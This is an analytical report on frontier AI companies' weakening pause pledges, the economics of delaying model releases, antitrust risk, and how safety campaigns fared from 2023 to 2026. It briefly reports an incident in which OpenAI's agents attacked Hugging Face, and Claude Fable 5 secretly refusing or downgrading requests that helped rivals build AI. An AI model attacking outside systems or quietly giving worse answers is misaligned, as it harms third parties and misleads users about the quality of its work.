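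Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required the company to pause training of more powerful models if its safety procedures fell behind. A footnote in the October 2024 version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a dangerous threshold without comparable protections. OpenAI similarly promised in December 2023 not to continue developing a model whose risks remained "critical" after safeguards. In April 2025 it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. Google DeepMind wrote in early 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

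The largest change came with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Anthropic had revised it four more times by July. In the latest version, Anthropic explains that its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

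Anthropic's stated reason is that overall risk depends on every developer. If one pauses while the rest continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research. The company adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

A campaigner who compensated Anthropic for every dollar lost to a pause would still face the objection that pausing alone makes the world less safe. The objection is reasonable for a small developer whose absence nobody would notice. It is weaker for one of the leaders, because others copy the leaders' methods and a visible pause puts pressure on regulators. The objection also serves the company's financial interest, so an outsider can't tell how much of a change in its policy came from the argument and how much from the money.

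The policy still contains some promises that depend on competitors. Anthropic commits to following its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This is close to what Stop The AI Race asks of chief executives, except that Anthropic itself decides whether this condition is met.

The threshold for automated research shows how little now follows automatically from a dangerous finding. Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress reaches double the rate the company would otherwise expect, for reasons that plausibly include automation. The doubling is measured against the fastest progress Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

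METR's October assessment of Anthropic gave an estimate close to that line. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises it as capabilities advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI doing research probably accounts for most of the increase. Because the baselines differ, this does not prove that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. If it has, the company's plan calls for ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, tests of how its models behave, stronger attacks on its own safeguards, and risk reports that outsiders review, but it does not include a pause.

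Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, then delayed a model nine months later. These decisions are consistent if the company objects more to open-ended promises than to delays. A six-week delay has an end date, which Amodei can move, and the company decides on it knowing what its rivals are doing. In 2023 it had promised to accept a delay of unknown length in unknown circumstances. Campaigners who ask for a fixed number of weeks may therefore have more success than those who ask for a rule.

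In a roadmap of 19 October, Anthropic planned to publish a policy framework on the speed of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The company thinks that rules against releasing dangerous models may also need to cover the speed of research.

### Limits that apply to every developer

A delay costs each developer less if they all accept it, because this removes the term gsT. In the first example, the cost falls from $2.7 billion to $1.5 billion.

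On the day Anthropic announced its delay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise it in stages as they demonstrate adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

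Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work on the idea, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and that developers could easily game it. Developers would also have a reason to shift effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks.

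Kaplan's objection is in effect that s, the share lost to rivals, would not really be zero. If a rival can stay under the limit and still build a better product, the developer that follows the spirit of the agreement loses customers to it. Suppose a limit with this loophole only halves s, to 0.05. A three-month delay then costs $2.1 billion, and half of the extra cost of acting alone remains.

Companies that agree to slow down together also take a legal risk. Competitors who jointly restrict what they sell usually break antitrust law, whatever their motive. Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September. They argue that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the American government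 for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman had said safety work did not have to wait for one.

The subscribers' complaint makes some economic sense. Roodman and Bye suggest that prices for a new level of performance fall so quickly partly because of competition. If all the developers wait, they compete less, and each can charge more for its existing models. A matched delay may therefore cost the companies less than $1.5 billion, with customers paying the difference.

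Plaintiffs who win American antitrust cases can collect three times their losses. If subscribers could show that an agreed three-month delay had lost them $1 billion, the companies would owe $3 billion between them. Suppose one developer expected to pay a quarter of that, $750 million, and put the chance of losing the case at 40%. The agreement would then add $300 million to its expected cost. Matching the delay saves it $1.2 billion, so it would still be $900 million better off. The legal risk could outweigh the saving if customers' losses were more than four times as large, and lawyers tend to advise companies against even discussing such an agreement.

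An antitrust exemption would remove this cost, but it might also protect talks that have little to do with safety. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption and welcomed guidance from regulators instead. Guidance would make companies less likely to lose a lawsuit, but they could still be sued.

A law that imposes the delay avoids the problem, because the companies have no agreement for anyone to challenge. CyberScoop reports that Amodei used the November announcement to urge the federal government to adopt training pauses. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. On the figures above, if a company expects to hold back its own models willingly, requiring its rivals to do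 the same is worth $1.2 billion to it. The company therefore has a financial reason to support the campaigners' law, even while it resists their demand that it pause alone.

### Does the cost have a ceiling?

Johnston claimed that the cost of falling behind might have no upper limit. We can use the formula to test a mild version of this claim by assuming that the customers lost in a three-month delay never come back, so that T is infinite. If the company discounts future profit by 1% a month, a permanent loss of gs a month is equivalent to losing gs/0.01 today. With the earlier inputs, that is $5 billion, and the whole delay costs $6.5 billion. Even if rivals took all of the new model's extra profit forever, the total would be about $52 billion, or 2.6% of the value of a $2 trillion company.

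A developer would lose more than that only if it lost its existing business or its place in the race for future models. Anthropic's prospectus lends some support to the fear of losing that place. Mowshowitz reads recursive self-improvement as the core of the company's business plan, and notes the prospectus's claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. If the first developer to automate its research gains a permanent lead, three months could determine which developer gets there first.

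The expected cost of such a disaster is its probability times the value of the company. At $2 trillion, a one in 740 chance adds $2.7 billion, as much as the whole first estimate, and a 1% chance adds $20 billion. The company's value sets an upper limit on this cost, but the limit is too high to be useful, and the answer depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody has measured.

The same delay leaves a developer further behind when progress is faster. At the current rate measured by METR, a developer three months behind faces a rival whose models handle tasks 1.78 times as long. If task length doubled every 1.8 months instead, the gap would be 3.2 times, and at 0.9 months it would be about ten times. A pause condition that applies only once AI has automated research would therefore take effect when waiting sets a developer back most. The developer would then have more reason to break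 its promise than at any earlier point. Companies would give up less if campaigners won a pause sooner.

The gap becomes permanent only if AI-driven gains keep producing further gains. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes a loop in which better models supply more research labour, which increases total research effort, which produces better models. He thinks METR's findings are strong evidence for the first step. The second step is less secure, because experiments need computing power, and too little of it could slow the loop even with unlimited researchers. Davidson moderately raised his estimate of the likelihood of an intelligence explosion but considers one far from inevitable. Delaying a release also does not shrink a developer's computing budget, so a late company might catch up by running more experiments.

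Investors' reaction to Anthropic's announcement is further evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that any delay would be fatal. If investors had believed that a six-week delay carried an extra 1% risk of ruin, the shares should have fallen by about 1%, other things being equal, but they rose. The same announcement also included proposals that would restrain rivals, which may have raised the share price, and investors can be wrong about a technology this new.

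### The campaign harm at which conceding pays

Under Johnston's rule, a developer concedes when the harm from a campaign is at least the cost of conceding minus any reward. The table shows this break-even harm for several demands, holding g at $500 million and T at 24 months and assuming that the share lost to rivals grows in proportion to the delay. The last column shows how much revenue customers would have to withdraw to cause the same harm, if the developer loses 29 cents of profit for each dollar of revenue lost.

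| Demand | Break-even harm | Sales a boycott would have to take away |
|---|---|---|
| Block a capability worth 5% of the model's extra profit, for two years | $0.6 billion | $2.1 billion (3% of a year's sales) |
| Delay of six weeks, alone | $1.2 billion | $4.3 billion (6%) |
| Delay of three months, matched by rivals | $1.5 billion | $5.2 billion (8%) |
| Delay of three months, alone | $2.7 billion | $9.3 billion (14%) |
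| Delay of six months, alone | $5.4 billion | $18.6 billion (28%) |
| Delay of a year, alone | $10.8 billion | $37 billion (55%) |

No boycott described so far comes near these sums. Fruit of the Loom lost $50 million in sales over its Honduran factory. But $2.7 billion is only 0.14% of the value of a $2 trillion company, about a third of the smallest average fall in share price that King and Soule estimated for protests. Their estimates come from other companies in an earlier period, so they are weak grounds for assuming that a march outside Anthropic's office would reduce its value by $8 billion. A campaign might still harm a company more through its investors than through its customers.

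Harris's reply to Johnston was that if months are so valuable, anything that threatens to cost a company months is a powerful threat. The formula makes this exact. With the same assumptions, each month of lone delay costs $900 million, whether the developer chose the delay or campaigners forced it. Suppose a campaign has a probability q of holding the developer up for m months, for example by persuading a regulator to open an inquiry. Refusing costs 900qm million dollars and agreeing to a delay of d months costs 900d million. The developer should agree if

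qm ≥ d

A campaign with a 50% chance of causing a six-month hold-up can win a three-month delay whether a month is worth $900 million or $9 billion, because the value of a month cancels out. Harris was right on this point, and Johnston had good reason to become less certain. High stakes protect a developer only against campaigns whose harm does not grow with the stakes, such as bad publicity that drives away a fixed number of customers.

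The condition is still hard to meet, because campaigners must be able to impose an expected hold-up as long as the delay they ask for. A matched delay is easier to win because it costs the developer $500 million a month instead of $900 million, so an expected hold-up of 1.7 months is enough to win a three-month delay. But campaigners then have to press several companies at once, and each company must believe that the others will agree.

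These figures assume that decision-makers care only about profit, but Anthropic's legal structure lets them consider other things. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally elect a majority of the directors, and the co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Directors who valued a three-month delay at $1 billion on safety grounds would accept it once the expected harm of refusing reached $1.7 billion, instead of $2.7 billion. The same structure makes it harder to pressure the company through its investors, since shareholders who wanted to start or end a delay could not outvote the founders.

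## What AI companies have agreed to under pressure

If the estimates above are roughly right, campaigners should be able to get documents and disclosures from AI developers, but should fail when they ask one developer to delay on its own. Eight cases since 2023 allow a rough check. In each, outsiders publicly made a safety demand of frontier AI developers, which either answered publicly or did not answer. Three cases combined a cheap demand with an expensive one, and the table lists these demands separately, for a total of eleven rows.

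| Demand | Who asked, and how | Likely cost to the company | Answer | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain in person why the work continues (Anthropic, 2025) | Guido Reichstadter, hunger strike | An hour of the chief executive's time | None by the ninth day | The strike went on |
| Tell users when hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 apply (Anthropic, 2026) | AI researchers, public criticism | Very little | Yes, with an apology | Change announced within days |
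| Publish safety reports on time and name outside testers (Google, 2025) | Governance experts, then PauseAI and 60 British lawmakers, open letter | Staff time, unless the report holds up a release | Short report, published late | Later reports still named no testers |
| Publish a safety framework (20 companies, 2024) | Governments at the Seoul summit, later The Midas Project | Perhaps $4 million each | Yes | 12 of 20 had done so by December 2025 |
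| Leave states more power in a draft AI bill (Anthropic, 2026) | Safety advocates, public criticism | Redrafting, and perhaps more state rules to obey | Yes | A promise of new wording |
| Promise to pause if every rival does (Google DeepMind, 2025) | Michaël Trazzi, hunger strike | Nothing unless every rival agrees | Partly, four months later | Spoken support from Demis Hassabis |
| Refuse surveillance and autonomous weapons work, end political donations (OpenAI, 2026) | QuitGPT, subscriber boycott | A Pentagon contract and the government's goodwill | No | OpenAI cited "technical safeguards" in the contract |
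| Make it easier for the government to block a model (Anthropic, 2026) | Safety advocates, public criticism | Months of profit from any blocked model | No | An offer of further talks |
| Stop if risks pass a threshold the company has set (20 companies, 2024) | Governments at the Seoul summit | Open-ended | Yes | Four leading companies weakened their pause pledges |
| Pause the largest training runs for six months (all developers, 2023) | Future of Life Institute, open letter | Billions of dollars at 2026 profits | No | No developer paused |
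| Stop building frontier AI (Anthropic, 2025) | Guido Reichstadter, hunger strike | The whole business | None by the ninth day | The strike went on |

The costs are outsiders' guesses. The figures for a framework and a pause come from the earlier estimates for a company of Anthropic's size, and the rest of the ranking is a judgement. DeepMind's conditional promise is the hardest to rank. If a three-month pause matched by rivals would cost DeepMind $1.5 billion, and there was a 1% chance of every rival agreeing, the promise had an expected cost of $15 million.

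Companies granted five of the six cheapest demands at least in part, and none of the five most expensive for long. If cost made no difference, all five wins would fall among the six cheapest of the eleven demands 1.3% of the time by chance. But that counts partial concessions as wins. Only two demands, the ones about Fable 5 and the states' powers, were granted in full without many companies failing to deliver, and two wins would both fall in the cheaper group 27% of the time by chance. The cases are also not a random sample, and anyone who ranks the costs now knows which demands failed and will be tempted to rate those as expensive.

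The cases with two demands are better evidence, because the company, the critics and the timing are the same for both demands. Companies did more about the cheaper demand in the Seoul and draft bill cases. In the hunger strike at Anthropic, the company did no more about the cheaper demand than about the more expensive one.

### One bill, two demands

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to make that case to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. The bill would also override some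 state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker and might make it legally harder than it already was to stop a dangerous model. The draft would not require evaluators to be licensed, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

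Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered critics of the company's draft bill, and *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply. Cimino said Anthropic would change the wording to make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut a model down. He said it was probably time to revisit the damage thresholds, which the draft had copied from California law. He defended the court's role in blocking models, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and that a government could abuse it, and said only that Anthropic looked forward to more discussion.

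Anthropic therefore gave way where the cost was small. Blocking could cost it far more. The inputs used to estimate the cost of delays imply that a developer loses about $900 million a month when its model is off the market while rivals sell theirs. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had already ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 in June, within days of the model's release, citing national security.

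Mowshowitz accepts that governments could abuse such a power, but thinks they have to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. To him, Anthropic seems to be putting its business interests first. Cimino's argument about abuse would be reasonable even if Anthropic had no money at stake, so we can't separate the two motives in this case. The same critics used the same arguments on two points that week, and Anthropic changed its wording on one and politely refused the other.

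### Cheap demands that companies turned down

Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop, but told reporters he would settle for less. Futurism's *Defiance AI-o* quotes him as saying that if Dario Amodei was not willing to stop, "he owes me an explanation, to my face". A meeting would have cost Anthropic almost no money. But a chief executive who meets one hunger striker can expect others, and anything Amodei said would have been a public answer to the charge, quoted in The San Francisco Standard (2025), that the company's actions were reckless and already harming society. Johnston counted the risk of looking like an easy target as part of the concession cost, and here it may have been nearly all of it.

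Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model report, which it calls a model card. It had promised to publish such information, first to the American government and later at the Seoul summit. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the documents were "forthcoming", but a week later Google had still not published them. When a six-page card did appear, Fortune quoted an AI governance expert who called its safety information "meager". Google said any suggestion that it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

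According to PauseAI's timeline, Google updated the card on 28 April to mention outside testers without naming them. In its reports up to June, Google still did not name them or state whether governments had taken part. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed PauseAI's open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, as Fortune (2025) reports. The letter asked for a specific timetable for future safety reports. Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments, but also disclosed that Britain's AI Security Institute was among the model's testers. PauseAI had spent months asking for that kind of detail. Google also said that the institute had received the model only after the public did.

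Committing to a timetable for publishing reports can delay a model's release. If a company promises a full report on release day and the tests are not finished, it has to hold the model back, at a cost of about $200 million a week on the inputs used above. Those inputs came from Anthropic's sales, so Google's figure would differ. A promise to publish "soon" has no such risk, which may be why Google eventually supplied the facts but not the dates.

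Anthropic responded much faster to researchers who objected to Claude Fable 5. It had planned to limit the model's ability to help develop competing AI models, without telling users when the limits applied. Within days of the release, it told WIRED that it would make the limits visible and said, "We made the wrong trade-off and we apologize". Under the new rule, users learn when the model has refused or downgraded their request (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Anthropic kept the limits themselves, so it gave up very little.

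The critics in this case were also customers. A researcher who cannot tell whether a model is deliberately giving worse answers has a good reason to use another company's model, and can switch the same day. The lawmakers who wrote to Google had no comparable way to reduce its sales. Both groups demanded disclosure, and the difference in how much harm each could do to the company probably explains more of the difference in outcome than the small difference in cost.

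The Seoul pledge fits this reading too. Sixteen companies signed it, promising to publish their frameworks by a summit in France in early 2025, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six of the other eight had published nothing, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, while IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had covered only AI that runs on its devices. The six included the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging both to publish a full framework.

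If a framework costs a few million dollars at most, cost does not explain why six of the twenty signatories had published nothing ten months after the deadline. The Midas Project published a tracker that rated each signatory. In Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, the group's director, Johnston, called on them all to follow through. An American watchdog's rating probably does almost no harm to Mistral or Z.ai, so even a very cheap demand was easy to ignore.

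### A large boycott and an expensive demand

The QuitGPT boycott put more pressure on a developer than any of the letters did, but it failed. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Anthropic lost the contract, and the government labelled it a "supply chain risk". Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the department, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*.

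The boycott's organisers give their terms in *Raving Against the Machine*. OpenAI's executives had to stop donating to Donald Trump and to the technology industry's campaign funds, and the company had to bar anyone from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The boycott would end only once the organisers had verified that both demands had been met. OpenAI replied that it had built "technical safeguards" into the contract, and this claim helped the boycott grow.

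By 2 March the movement claimed that 1.5 million people had taken action, though Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, notes that this included people who had only shared a message. Its count of people who had pledged to leave later reached about 2.5 million, according to Outlook Business' *'Cancel ChatGPT' Movement*. If one in ten of them had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost $60 million in sales a year, or $600 million if all of them had been paying. The cheapest concession in the earlier table of break-even harms was blocking one capability for two years, and a boycott would have to take away $2.1 billion for the company to break even by making it.

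So it isn't surprising that OpenAI kept its contract, which it valued for the government's goodwill as well as the money. The boycott clearly benefited Anthropic, though. Many of the users who left reportedly switched to Anthropic's Claude, which overtook ChatGPT as the top AI app in Apple's American store.

### Expensive steps that nobody had campaigned for

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon is hard to explain if companies give way to whoever can hurt them most. The pressure came from the American government, which could do the company far more harm than any campaign group could, and no safety campaign had asked Anthropic to hold out. Perhaps Anthropic expected customers and staff to reward it, but it could hardly have counted on a rival signing the same contract within hours and setting off a boycott. The simpler explanation is that its leaders were willing to lose something for the principle.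 Amodei says that at many points the company has given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" to act on its mission.

It is unclear how firm the principle was. The Future of Life Institute reports that when journalists asked Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

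OpenAI's decision to shelve a model in September and Anthropic's six-week delay in November were also expensive steps that no campaign had specifically demanded. Campaigners might reasonably claim some credit for Anthropic's delay, because it followed a good deal of pressure. In July, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They did so in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that eventually had 1,171 signatures. In September Amodei also called for a slower pace, and leaders of other large AI companies joined him within days, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.

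There are two problems with reading this sequence as a successful staff campaign. First, the signatories included Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, so some of the people making the demand were people a campaign would normally target. Second, Amodei credits other causes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that two things convinced him. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, identifies them as AI systems' growing ability to build their successors and the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Ball also notes that Amodei dismisses the 2023 pause letter as premature, because the models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks.

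A company's account of why it made a concession is weak evidence, because crediting campaigners invites more campaigns. Campaigners' accounts have the opposite bias, since they have reason to claim credit. During his hunger strike in London in September 2025, Trazzi asked DeepMind to state publicly that it would halt frontier development if the other major companies agreed to do so. In January 2026, Hassabis said something close to that. Nobody outside DeepMind knows whether the strike influenced him, and he had other reasons to consider the question in the intervening four months.

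### Pledges that grew weaker

At Seoul, the companies agreed to a pause condition as readily as they promised to publish a document, though it was a much bigger commitment. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company pledged to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them.

Two years later, the Future of Life Institute listed Meta, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among the companies that had weakened or abandoned their promises to pause unilaterally. One of the institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything lasting.

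As with the chicken pledge, a commitment's cost better explains which companies kept it than which signed it. The companies have also become more willing to say in general terms that a slowdown might be necessary. By July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option to slow or pause, and Hassabis had said he would support a pause. The institute noted that all of these statements depended on companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that others could verify, and that none specified what would start or end a pause. Stop The AI Race and Trazzi had wanted roughly this promise, which was among the demands that would cost companies least, and they got most of it, though not as a commitment. In November Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable".

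### Small demands or laws

Johnston launched The Midas Project because he thought campaigners had neglected the middle ground between dismissing companies' safety policies as public relations and calling for a worldwide moratorium. He wanted targeted demands that would bring the least responsible companies up to the standard of the rest. He sat on PauseAI's board at the time and considered regulation the most promising solution, but he argued for smaller demands because he thought regulation was arriving too slowly. He also believed that public campaigns had done much to limit the spread of genetically modified crops and nuclear power, despite the money at stake, and that these campaigns had gone too far. If he was right, campaigns have sometimes won very expensive outcomes.

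Amodei describes how inexpensive practices spread without a campaign. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice once a few people have done so. He has an obvious motive for telling this story, but it fits with advice The Midas Project received when it launched, that AI companies fear losing staff more than food companies do.

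Other writers think only law can secure the expensive measures. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the Seoul pledges in 2024 but said, in a statement quoted by Tech Monitor, that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany them. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, blamed a lack of regulation when Fortune (2025) asked him about the companies' poor safety grades. The campaign group Demand Progress' *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026) drew the same conclusion from reports that companies had overruled their own safety staff. People inside the industry make the argument most directly in the July statement, which says that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

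Events since 2023 partly support this side. The most expensive restriction on any released model in these years was the suspension of Fable 5, which a government imposed in days. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were publishing fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, which the Seoul deadline alone had not led them to do.

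California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but its maximum fine of $1 million is too small to deter violations by itself. According to Fortune (2026), The Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of failing to follow its framework when it released GPT-5.3 Codex, which the company had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. Whether or not the accusation is correct, a developer that gained a week by skipping a step in its framework could earn around two hundred times the maximum fine, based on the inputs used for delays.

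Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls Amodei's proposals a step in the right direction in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). But he thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If Lifland is right, no company could grant what is needed, however much it spent. Amodei would reply that a pause lets authoritarian states build the technology first, and that careful developers can make it safe. They disagree about how hard the safety problem is, which the history of corporate campaigns cannot settle.

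The two camps need not compete. Small demands gave legislators something to enforce, since SB 53 made binding a kind of document that companies had first published voluntarily. But a company can also use its own modest proposal to head off a stronger law, as Hashim feared Anthropic's bill would do. In March 2026 a coalition that included the privacy group EPIC (2026) asked OpenAI to withdraw a child safety measure it was sponsoring for the California ballot, arguing that the measure's protections were too narrow and that it limited families' ability to sue.

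Demands about lobbying have become more common for this reason, and they are cheaper to grant than the measures themselves. Suppose a company could raise the chance of a law requiring every developer to wait three months by 5 percentage points if it dropped its support for a weaker bill. If the law would cost the company $1.5 billion, the concession would cost it $75 million on average, compared with $2.7 billion for waiting three months alone. A critic of Trazzi's strike similarly suggested asking DeepMind to press the government to stop every company, since the others would almost certainly not agree to stop by themselves. In this example, the concession would produce an average delay of under five days, but the delay would apply to every developer.
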